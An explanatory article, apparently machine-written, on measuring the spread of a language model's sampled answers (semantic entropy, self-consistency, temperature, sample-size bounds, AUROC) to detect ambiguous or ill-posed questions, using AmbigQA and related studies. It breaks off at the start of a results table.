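# Using the spread of a language model's sampled answers to detect ambiguous or ill-posed questions

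## Why a model gives different answers to the same question

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses its words partly at random. Someone who asks it the same question twenty times will usually get many wordings and sometimes several different answers. Researchers use the spread of those answers, from nearly all the same to widely scattered, as a rough gauge of how far to trust the model. A wide spread might also be a sign that the question itself is at fault, because people can reasonably take it in two ways or because it leaves out something that any answer would need.

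*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the question "Where is the world cup going to be?" typically refers to the host country, but fans who live in that country may mean the cities hosting the games. Suppose someone asks a model this question twenty times and sorts the replies. The counts below are invented.

| Answer | Replies out of 20 (invented) |
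|---|---|
| The host country | 12 |
| A list of host cities | 6 |
| A country that is not the host | 2 |

Each reply is a sample, meaning one answer drawn at random with the question and settings unchanged. Replies that give the same answer in different words form an answer cluster, and this histogram has three. The two large clusters are good answers to two different interpretations of the question, and the small one is a mistake. Much of the method's difficulty comes from the fact that counts alone can't distinguish a second interpretation from an error, since each adds a bar.

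### How a sample comes about

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that exact reply. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, a low one makes the samples repetitive, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token.

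The probability of one exact reply is not the probability of an answer, because a model can name the same country in a great many sentences. To get the probability of the answer directly, one would have to add up all of those sentences, which nobody can do in practice. This is one reason why Cole and colleagues prefer to sample and count. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.5, stripped out capitals and punctuation, and treated replies as the same answer only if the remaining text matched exactly. (There are better ways to group replies, and several ways to boil the counts down to one number.)

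A sample can also include the model's working, called a chain of thought. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car park with three cars in it when two more arrive. A model can answer "5" directly, or it can first write that there are three cars, that two more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5. When researchers sample chains of thought, they normally compare only the final answers.

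### A formula for readings and answers

Cole and colleagues split the path from question to answer into two steps. First comes a reading of the question, then an answer to that reading:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{d} P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is an answer and *d* is a reading of the question. The chance that the model gives a certain answer is the chance that it adopts a reading times the chance that it then gives that answer, summed over all readings.

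The invented histogram fits this pattern. Suppose the model adopts the "which country" reading 70% of the time and the "which cities" reading 30% of the time. If it names the right country six times out of seven under the first reading and always gets the cities right under the second, then twenty replies should include 12 with the right country (0.7 × 6/7 = 60%), 6 with the cities (30%) and 2 with a wrong country (10%).

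The formula shows why ambiguity should widen a histogram: if the model divides its samples between readings that have different answers, its answers divide too. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proves that when every reading has exactly one answer that the model always gives, and no two readings share an answer, the entropy of the answers (a standard measure of spread) due to ambiguity equals the entropy of the readings. In that case, each bar in the histogram shows how often the model chose a particular reading.

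Neither condition is safe to assume, and a more basic problem is that models often put almost all of *P(d | q)* on one reading. Nahum and colleagues give the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar bills, but the American reading is much more likely. In the World Cup example, if the model adopted the country reading 98% of the time instead of 70%, the chance that twenty samples would all adopt it is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about two in three. Most runs of twenty would then contain no list of cities, even though the question is just as ambiguous.

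Ambiguity can also stay hidden when the model divides its samples between readings, because different readings can have the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Nahum and colleagues call this latent ambiguity, and it can still matter later in a conversation if a follow-up question depends on which measure the person meant. A more serious problem arises when the model has learned the facts for only one reading and gives the same guess for all of them.

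The formula is an idealisation. Cole and colleagues note that the best systems do not construct an explicit interpretation before they answer, so one cannot simply look up *P(d | q)* inside the model. The formula also doesn't specify what counts as a reading. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give a formula of the same form in which the hidden variable is the whole task the user has in mind, which a chatbot often has to guess at the start of a conversation.

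### Other causes of spread

The second factor in the formula, *P(a | d)*, can widen the histogram by itself, so even a clear question can produce a wide histogram. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different responses. When a question is ambiguous, the natural response is to ask the person which reading they meant.

Like an ambiguous question, an ill-posed one has no single answer, in this case because information is missing, contradictory or false. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. A model that assumes 10 kg in one sample and 20 kg in the next will produce doses of 50 mg and 100 mg. Here too, the model should ask for the missing information. When a question has a false premise, such as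 *"Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"*, an example from *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), the model should decline or point out the mistaken assumption rather than ask for clarification.

AbstentionBench also covers questions with no agreed answer, questions that depend on personal viewpoint, and questions whose answer has changed since the model's training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses the benchmark with the same categories and notes that the benchmark's labels distinguish only answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A model could therefore score well without being able to tell a missing fact from a false one.

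Some clear questions have many correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. Camel, scorpion and fennec fox are all correct, so the samples may well vary among them. Nothing needs fixing in this case, and the model should give any one of them.

A model's answers can also vary because it lacks the relevant fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The question is unambiguous, and more reasoning would not help, because a birthday follows no pattern. The model needs to look up the date or respond that it doesn't have it.

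In a slip, by contrast, the model has what it needs but makes a mistake while working out the answer. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3 and never gave the correct answer, 1, partly because the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spells the word out and reliably arrives at 1. The remedy for a slip is therefore to do the work step by step and check it.

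Wang and colleagues developed a method called self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought for a question and takes the most common final answer. They supposed that correct chains of thought, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree with each other. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with a single attempt to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. The most common answer can still be wrong, however, as it was among the ten direct answers in the letter-counting example.

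The right remedy for a model's uncertainty depends on the cause. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify the cause, using 650 cases in which the obstacle was a missing document, an ambiguous query or the model's own limited ability. The model had to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning step by step. The best of six models, all released in 2023 or 2024, chose correctly in 55% of cases, while a model that attributed every case to ambiguity would have scored 38%. Several models came close to doing that. Llama-3-70B identified 97% of the ambiguous queries but only 2% of the cases where its own ability was the problem. In one example, a clear request for a yoga class in New York came with a stray document about classes in London, and the model might ask whether the user meant London.

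These models were given a list of options, which probably makes them look more willing to ask for clarification than they are. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they are simply given the question.

### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit badly

Much of the literature sorts uncertainty into two older categories, epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which more training data would not improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

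Researchers usually classify ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) does so, as do Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, who call such uncertainty irreducible. One of their examples is a question about what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, to which "dyslexia" and "anagram" are both valid answers. Kirchhof and colleagues object that this uncertainty is reducible, because a single reply from the user would settle which was meant. They add that calling ambiguity epistemic does not work well either. Better training cannot remove it, because even a model with every fact about the world would lack information about what this user meant.

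Cole and colleagues avoid the problem by distinguishing "denotational" uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the question means, from uncertainty about the answer. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) replaces the old two-way division with a longer list of sources. Goloburda and colleagues group sources of uncertainty by the response each one calls for, which seems the most useful approach for deciding what a system should do when its sampled answers vary widely.

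### AmbigQA, the usual test set

To test whether spread detects ambiguity, researchers need questions that people have already marked as ambiguous or clear. Most use AmbigNQ, a dataset that Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) introduced in *AmbigQA* and built from 14,042 real Google searches. (Many papers call the dataset AmbigQA, which is strictly the name of the task.) Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question to fit each answer, changing as little as possible.

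One person searched for when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Another asked how many sacks Clay Matthews has in his career, but two American football players have that name, one with 69.5 sacks and the other with 91.5. In a sample of 100 items, 39% involved an unclear reference to an event and 23% an unclear reference to a person or thing. Often the second meaning becomes clear only after some reading on Wikipedia, which people looking something up have not yet done, so few of these searchers were being careless.

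Min and colleagues report that more than half of the questions are ambiguous. The figure depends somewhat on how hard one looks. In the test portion, where two workers searched independently and a third checked the results, 56% of questions had several answers. In the training portion, with one worker per question, it was 47%, and Min and colleagues presume that the lone workers missed some. (The test portion also contains more of the difficult questions.)

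Whether a question counts as ambiguous also depends on the definition. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. By this rule, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, since Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. They reclassified 206 questions from the collection that earlier work had treated as ambiguous, including one about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, whose listed answers were a peak, a state and a country. The World Cup question would arguably be reclassified too, since a host country and its host cities are compatible answers. But a fan who wanted the cities and was told the country still lacks the answer, so the looser definition has some merit.

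### Scoring a detector with AUROC

Such labels let us test how well any measure of spread separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. The usual metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question has a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three ambiguous questions have spreads of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and three clear ones have spreads of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The ambiguous question has the wider spread in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.3 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC is appealing largely because it doesn't require choosing a cut-off above which a spread counts as wide.

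An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which two groups the score is meant to separate. In *Clarify When Necessary* and in Cole and colleagues' calibration tests, it measures how well a confidence score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Nahum and colleagues use it to measure how well a score separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. A measure of spread can do well at the first task and poorly at the second, for instance if most of the spread comes from gaps in the model's knowledge.

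## From repeated answers to a measure of spread

To measure the spread of answers to one question, a researcher fixes the prompt and chooses a temperature and a number of samples. The researcher then reduces each reply to its final answer, groups the answers into clusters, computes a score and compares it with a threshold. All of these choices affect the result, so two people can measure different spreads for the same question and model.

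### Keeping the prompt and the model fixed

Every sample needs the same prompt and a fresh conversation. If the model's earlier answers are still in the conversation, it may repeat them or steer away from them, and either would distort the counts. The prompt usually contains more than the question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) told models to answer "in a single brief but complete sentence", and many researchers also include a few example questions with their answers. These details affect whether ambiguity shows up as spread. With no limit on length, a model might name both the host country and the host cities of the World Cup. If it has to be brief, it will probably pick one, and its choice can differ between samples.

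The model has to stay the same too, which can be hard to ensure. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, sent 100 simple questions about compass directions to what appeared to be the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo through two companies' interfaces, 90 times each. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. They recommend recording the model version, interface, settings and date of every experiment.

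### What temperature does to the spread

Suppose that each possible answer is a single token, and that the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are the probabilities at a temperature of 1. At any other temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

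At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each by 0.46 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Chance that ten samples all give A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.06% |

Every row uses the same question and model, but ten identical answers are about fourteen times as likely at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1. A reported spread therefore means little unless the sampling temperature is reported with it.

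Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps just enough of them to reach a given total probability. In the example, a top-p setting of 0.85 would keep A and B and remove C, so C would never appear in any sample. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50.

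Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that for a single choice like this one, raising the temperature never reduces the entropy. This doesn't always hold for longer answers, because the software applies the temperature to one token at a time. In their two-token counterexample, the first token is almost a coin toss. After one outcome the second token is nearly certain, and after the other it is also close to a coin toss. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the entropy slightly, from about 1.05 to 1.08 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), because the model more often picks the first token that leaves the second one open. Whether this matters in real language models is an open question.

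Differences in phrasing can have a larger effect. Suppose the model can phrase answer A in one way, with probability 0.4, and answer B in three ways, with probability 0.2 each, and that the first token determines which of the four it uses. At a temperature of 1, B leads by 60% to 40%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling them to sum to 1. That gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a total of 0.12 (three times 0.04), so A becomes the more common answer, by 57% to 43%.

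There is no agreed best temperature. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) notes that a low temperature understates a model's uncertainty, while a high one adds unrelated noise. In *HACK* (2025), for example, Mistral models gave more wrong answers with apparent certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) suggests that high temperatures add noise because drawing one unsuitable token makes more of them likely. The quality of the text therefore drops quickly above a certain temperature.

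Experiments have found different best temperatures. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) got their best results at 0.5 with OPT, an early open model. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B on trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.77 at a temperature of 1, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.85 at a temperature they tuned on questions with known answers. But in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy (the entropy of the distribution over answer clusters) kept performing better as the temperature rose to 1.4, the highest tested. These experiments mostly tested how well the methods detect wrong answers, so the best temperature for detecting ambiguity could be different.

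A model's answers can vary even at a temperature of 0, where one would expect no spread. Blackwell and colleagues tested six models available in 2024 and found no combination of settings that made all of them give the same answers every time. Only one, a small version of Llama 3 running on a single Mac, always repeated its answers when given a fixed random seed. Variation can arise when computers working in parallel carry out the same calculations in a different order. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

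### From replies to answer clusters

The next step is to reduce each reply to its final answer. Cole and colleagues note that this can be as simple as removing punctuation or as complex as running code or finding the answer at the end of a chain of thought. A poor rule might extract the wrong number from the model's working, or keep only the first of two answers in a reply that covers both readings. Some replies contain no answer because the model declines or asks what the user meant. It makes sense to give these their own category, because a request for clarification is direct evidence that the question is unclear, and dropping it would make the samples look more consistent than they were.

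The next step is to group equivalent answers into clusters. Exact matching takes little computation and works tolerably when answers are a word or two long, but it puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" in different clusters. Cole and colleagues briefly tried using a trained model to judge whether two answers were equivalent, but it did not meaningfully improve their confidence scores, perhaps because their prompts produced short answers. With full sentences, exact matching would produce almost as many clusters as samples.

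Kuhn and colleagues instead group two answers together if each implies the other. They take the samples one at a time and compare each with one member of every existing cluster. A smaller language model is given the question with each answer and predicts whether the first answer implies the second, then whether the second implies the first. If both tests succeed, the sample joins the cluster, and if it fits no cluster, it starts a new one. The model needs the question because a short answer like "Paris" makes a complete claim only as a reply, for example to a question about the capital of France. Ten samples require at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions. When they checked 300 generated answers by hand, the method was right for 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

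The rule separates answers that differ only in precision. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and got "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method created two clusters and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. By the same logic, "Rome" and "Italy" would be separate answers to the Colosseum question, although both are correct. Anyone who looks for ambiguity this way will mistake some differences in detail for differences in meaning.

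McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared several grouping methods with a person's judgement, using 100 replies to each of 131 questions that have more than one correct answer. On the questions where the person put all the replies in one cluster, a general-purpose language model (GPT-4o-mini) wrongly split 20% of the pairs of replies, and a small model trained to detect entailment wrongly split 11%. On the questions with several clusters, both models agreed with the person on about 85% of pairs. Grouping by numerical similarity between sentences agreed on 66% to 82%, depending on the method and on how close two sentences had to be to be grouped together.

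Long replies are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by mentioning different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model break each biography into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to each question and measured their spread. Computer programs can be compared more directly by running them and grouping those that behave alike.

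### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy because the more obvious measure, the entropy of the exact wording, counts every paraphrase as uncertainty. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Group the replies by mutual entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each cluster, and compute the entropy of the totals.

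In symbols, with *x* for the question, *s* for a reply and *c* for a cluster:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the probability is in one cluster and highest when the clusters are equally likely. In their illustration, a model asked for the capital of France gives three replies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the replies are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the semantic entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two merge into a cluster with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. The entropy of the wording is 0.94 in both cases.

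The third step needs the probability of each reply, which the companies that run commercial models do not always disclose. Farquhar and colleagues offer a "discrete" version that instead uses the share of samples in each cluster, and it performed about as well. Counting samples also avoids errors caused by temperature settings. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common software reports token probabilities for a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the user sampled at. Someone who samples at 0.5 and weights the replies by the reported probabilities would be weighting samples from one distribution by probabilities from another.

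Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to predict whether a model's answer is correct. When their largest model answered a trivia question correctly, its ten samples formed 1.9 clusters on average, compared with 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.83, only slightly better than the 0.79 they got by counting clusters.

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random numbers used for sampling. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answered KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the wording. The method is not meant to catch errors that a model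 makes consistently, such as repeating a common misconception from its training data. They also did not try to separate uncertainty caused by the question from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, so they did not design semantic entropy to detect ambiguity.

### Five measures of one histogram

Ten sampled answers might fall into three clusters of six, three and one. Entropy is one of several ways to turn these counts into a number that measures their spread.

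| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 1 − 6/10 | 0.4 |
| Entropy | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 nats |
| Effective number of answers | e raised to the power 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Distinct answers | count of the clusters | 3 |
| Chance that two different samples agree | (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) | 0.4 |

The variation ratio is the share of samples outside the largest cluster. Subtracting it from 1 gives the confidence score used in self-consistency. Cole and colleagues use a similar score, the share of samples that match the model's answer at temperature 0. This can differ from the largest cluster's share because the answer at temperature 0 is not always the most common one among the samples.

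Entropy is easier to interpret when converted into an effective number of answers. An entropy of 0.90 nats corresponds to about 2.5 equally likely answers.

Counting distinct answers is simpler still, but one stray answer adds as much to the count as a cluster of five. The count also tends to grow with the number of samples, because more rare answers appear. Cole and colleagues warn about this problem with their own diversity score, which is 1 minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples, or 0.7 here.

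The last measure in the table is the chance that two samples picked at random from the ten belong to the same cluster, so it falls as the spread rises. Researchers can also apply it to wrong answers alone to see how often errors coincide.

The measures can rank questions differently. If ten sampled answers to one question split six and four, and ten to another split six, one, one, one and one, the variation ratio is 0.4 for both. The entropy is 0.67 nats for the first and 1.23 for the second, or about 2.0 and 3.4 effective answers. The first split looks more like a question with two readings, and the second more like a model that gives one answer most often and otherwise guesses. Screening for ambiguity by entropy alone would rank the second question higher.

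### Setting a threshold

A system needs a threshold to act on a score. Cole and colleagues describe a system that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. A system that looks for ambiguity could ask a clarifying question instead. Choosing a sensible threshold requires questions that people have already labelled, and the threshold is only good for the settings that produced the scores. The answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90 nats at a temperature of 1 but only 0.59 at 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag the question only at the higher temperature. Changing the number of samples or the grouping method can also change whether a question is flagged.

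A threshold's usefulness also depends on the proportion of questions that are ambiguous. Suppose a threshold flags 70% of ambiguous questions and 30% of clear ones. If half of all questions are ambiguous, as is roughly true of AmbigNQ, then 70% of the flagged questions are ambiguous. If only one question in ten is ambiguous, the AUROC stays the same but the figure drops to about 21%, and most requests for clarification would annoy someone who had asked a clear question.

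Researchers can avoid choosing one threshold by averaging over all of them. Farquhar and colleagues drop the most uncertain questions step by step, record the model's accuracy on the rest at each step, and report the area under the resulting curve. Cole and colleagues report a figure closer to practical use, the largest share of questions that a system can answer while staying at least 80% accurate. Both figures measure how well an uncertainty score identifies wrong answers, so a wide spread would count against the score on a question that the model interprets in two ways and answers correctly each time.

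### What a few samples can rule out

Studies of this kind typically use about ten samples, partly because generating and comparing replies takes a lot of computation. Ten may be plenty for ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong, since Lamb and colleagues found that the AUROC hardly changed between 5 and 25 samples. Ten samples are much less reliable for showing that the model has no other answer, even when they all agree.

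If the other answers have a combined probability of ε, the chance that *k* independent samples all miss them is (1 − ε)^*k*. To bring that chance down to δ or below, one needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

samples, where the brackets mean rounding up. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, use this formula to decide how many programs to sample before concluding that a coding model has settled on one interpretation of a task. They draw programs one at a time and stop as soon as two of them behave differently, so they need the full number only when all the programs agree. With δ set at 5%, the formula gives the following bounds.

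| Samples, all in agreement | Other answers could still have a combined probability of up to about |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If ten samples all agree, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the other answers have a combined probability below about 26%. An answer that the model would give one time in five could easily be missing from the histogram. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 agreeing samples. In the World Cup example, a model that adopted the "which cities" reading 2% of the time would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of producing at least one list of cities.

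These bounds apply to the temperature at which the samples were drawn. If a model chooses between two single-token answers, ten agreeing samples at a temperature of 0.5 are consistent with the other answer having a probability as high as 26% at that temperature, which corresponds to 37% at a temperature of 1. A small sample drawn at a low temperature can therefore miss an answer that the model would give more than a third of the time at a temperature of 1. The bounds also cover only the model's own answers, so more samples will not reveal a reading that people see but the model never adopts.

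### Why small samples understate entropy

Entropy measured from samples is lower on average than the model's true entropy. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, its true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two samples will agree half the time, giving a measured entropy of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.69. The average is 0.35, half the true value.

The shortfall shrinks as the sample grows. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives its main term as (*r* − 1)/(2*n*) nats for *r* possible answers and *n* samples. For three answers and ten samples that is 0.1, which would raise the 0.90 in the worked example to about 1.0. However, the approximation assumes a large sample and requires the number of possible answers, which nobody knows for a language model. McCabe and colleagues consider a model with several possible answers, in which the second most common is half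 as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With five such answers, the rarest has a probability of about 9%, and ten samples will miss it 40% of the time.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings, and researchers have borrowed their solutions. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) describes a classic one, the Good–Turing estimate, which puts the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen category at roughly the share of observations whose category has appeared only once. In the histogram of six, three and one, that share is one in ten. The Chao–Shen estimator then scales down the observed shares to leave room for unseen answers and gives extra weight to rare answers. This raises the entropy in the example from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats.

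McCabe and colleagues tested a refined version of this correction on five models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the entropy of 100 samples as the true value. The uncorrected entropy of ten samples was too low on average, and the correction brought it closer to the true value on all four sets of questions. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, many of which have several correct answers, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 2.04 to 0.73. But no correction removes the bias in every case, and McCabe and Huang found that the estimators with the least bias tended to vary most from one set of samples to the next.

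The bias is larger for questions with many rare answers, so it makes those questions look more like the rest. It can therefore change the ranking of questions and the AUROC, which a uniform bias would not. McCabe and colleagues point out that if the grouping method often splits equivalent answers, the final entropy can be too high even though the formula makes it too low.

Corrections based on the Good–Turing estimate don't change the entropy estimate when all the samples agree. No cluster has appeared only once, so the estimated chance of an unseen answer is zero and the estimated entropy stays at zero. By the bound above, ten agreeing samples are still compatible with a second answer with a probability of 26%. The true entropy would then be 0.57 nats, or higher if several answers shared the 26%.

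## How well spread identifies ambiguous factual questions

Researchers have tested whether measures of spread can predict when a model's answer is wrong and when people will judge a question ambiguous. On factual questions, a wide spread predicts wrong answers fairly well. It predicts ambiguity poorly, and in several experiments it did so barely better than guessing.

### Two tests on the same model

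Cole and colleagues ran both tests on PaLM-540B, with ten samples per question. They compared their two confidence scores, repetition and diversity, with likelihood, the probability of the model's exact output. Repetition is the share of samples that match the model's answer at temperature 0. Diversity falls as the number of distinct answers rises.

For AmbigQA, which mixes clear and ambiguous questions, the prompt contained six worked examples. Three had ambiguous questions, which the prompt restated more precisely before answering. The model could do the same with a new question. Asked "Where does the new fallout game take place?", it should restate the question to specify Fallout 76 and then answer "Appalachia". Cole and colleagues call this "disambiguate then answer". They compared only the final answers, not the restatements.

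The table gives the AUROC of each score for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Score | Clear questions only | AmbigQA (clear and ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.843 | 0.731 |
| Diversity | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Repetition | 0.830 | 0.821 |

Likelihood did best on clear questions but fell well behind on the mixed set. The prompt may explain part of that drop, since restating the question makes the output longer and its exact wording less probable. Repetition still worked well on the mixed set, and it didn't need many samples. Its AUROC on AmbigQA was 0.769 with three samples, 0.801 with five and 0.821 with ten. It also worked with a weak model. The smallest version of PaLM answered only 15% of the AmbigQA questions correctly, but repetition separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.814.

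The practical benefit was largest for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions. Selecting questions by repetition among the sampled answers let the model answer 53% of the AmbigQA questions while staying at least 80% accurate on those it answered, compared with only 27% when selecting by likelihood.

Cole and colleagues then tested six methods of predicting which questions people had labelled ambiguous. Two used the spread of the answers, two checked whether the model had restated the question, and two asked the model whether the question was ambiguous. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

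The paper's appendix reports that, for every method, at most 53% of the questions it flagged were truly ambiguous. The reported accuracy of 58% would require a share of about 56%, so the two figures can't both be exact. With either figure, a flag gave almost no information about whether a question was ambiguous.

### How one score can pass one test and fail the other

Cole and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the answer to any reading of the question. Under that rule, a model that always adopts the same reading, and knows the answer to the question read that way, is both consistent and counted as right.

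| Question | Spread | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, and the model knows the answer | Narrow | Right |
| Clear, and the model doesn't know the answer | Wide | Wrong |
| Ambiguous, and the model adopts one reading and knows its answer | Narrow | Right |
| Ambiguous, and the model knows no reading's answer | Wide | Wrong |

If each case makes up a quarter of the questions, spread identifies the wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for detecting ambiguity is 0.5, because half of the ambiguous questions and half of the clear ones have a wide spread.

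Spread can detect ambiguity only when the model knows the answers to two readings of a question and divides its samples between them. If the model did this for half of the questions in the third row, the AUROC for ambiguity would rise to 0.63 (counting ties as half), but the AUROC for errors would fall to 0.88, because some right answers would come with a wide spread.

PaLM's results look more like the original table. Repetition predicted errors almost as well on the mixed questions as on the clear ones, which would be surprising if PaLM had often divided its samples between two right answers. This evidence is weak because the two sets used different prompts, but other models also tend to answer only one reading of a question.

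The table leaves out wrong answers that a model gives consistently, which also make errors harder to predict from spread. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy predicts errors with an AUROC of only 0.58.

Cole and colleagues explain the failure differently, suggesting that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous and that ambiguity depends on the interpreter as well as the question. The people who typed these questions into Google presumably thought they were clear. For example, the answer to "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" depends on when it is asked, even though the question seems to have only one reading. If Cole and colleagues are right, AmbigQA's labels partly reflect how the annotators read each question, and no detector could match the labels perfectly.

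That can't be the whole explanation, however, because other methods predict the same labels much better than chance.

### Results on newer models

Staliūnaitė and colleagues repeated the ambiguity test in June 2026 with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 and computed six measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy. They also recorded each model's internal representations, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the ambiguity labels with Llama-3.1-8B.

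| Signal | AmbigQA | TriviaQA | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
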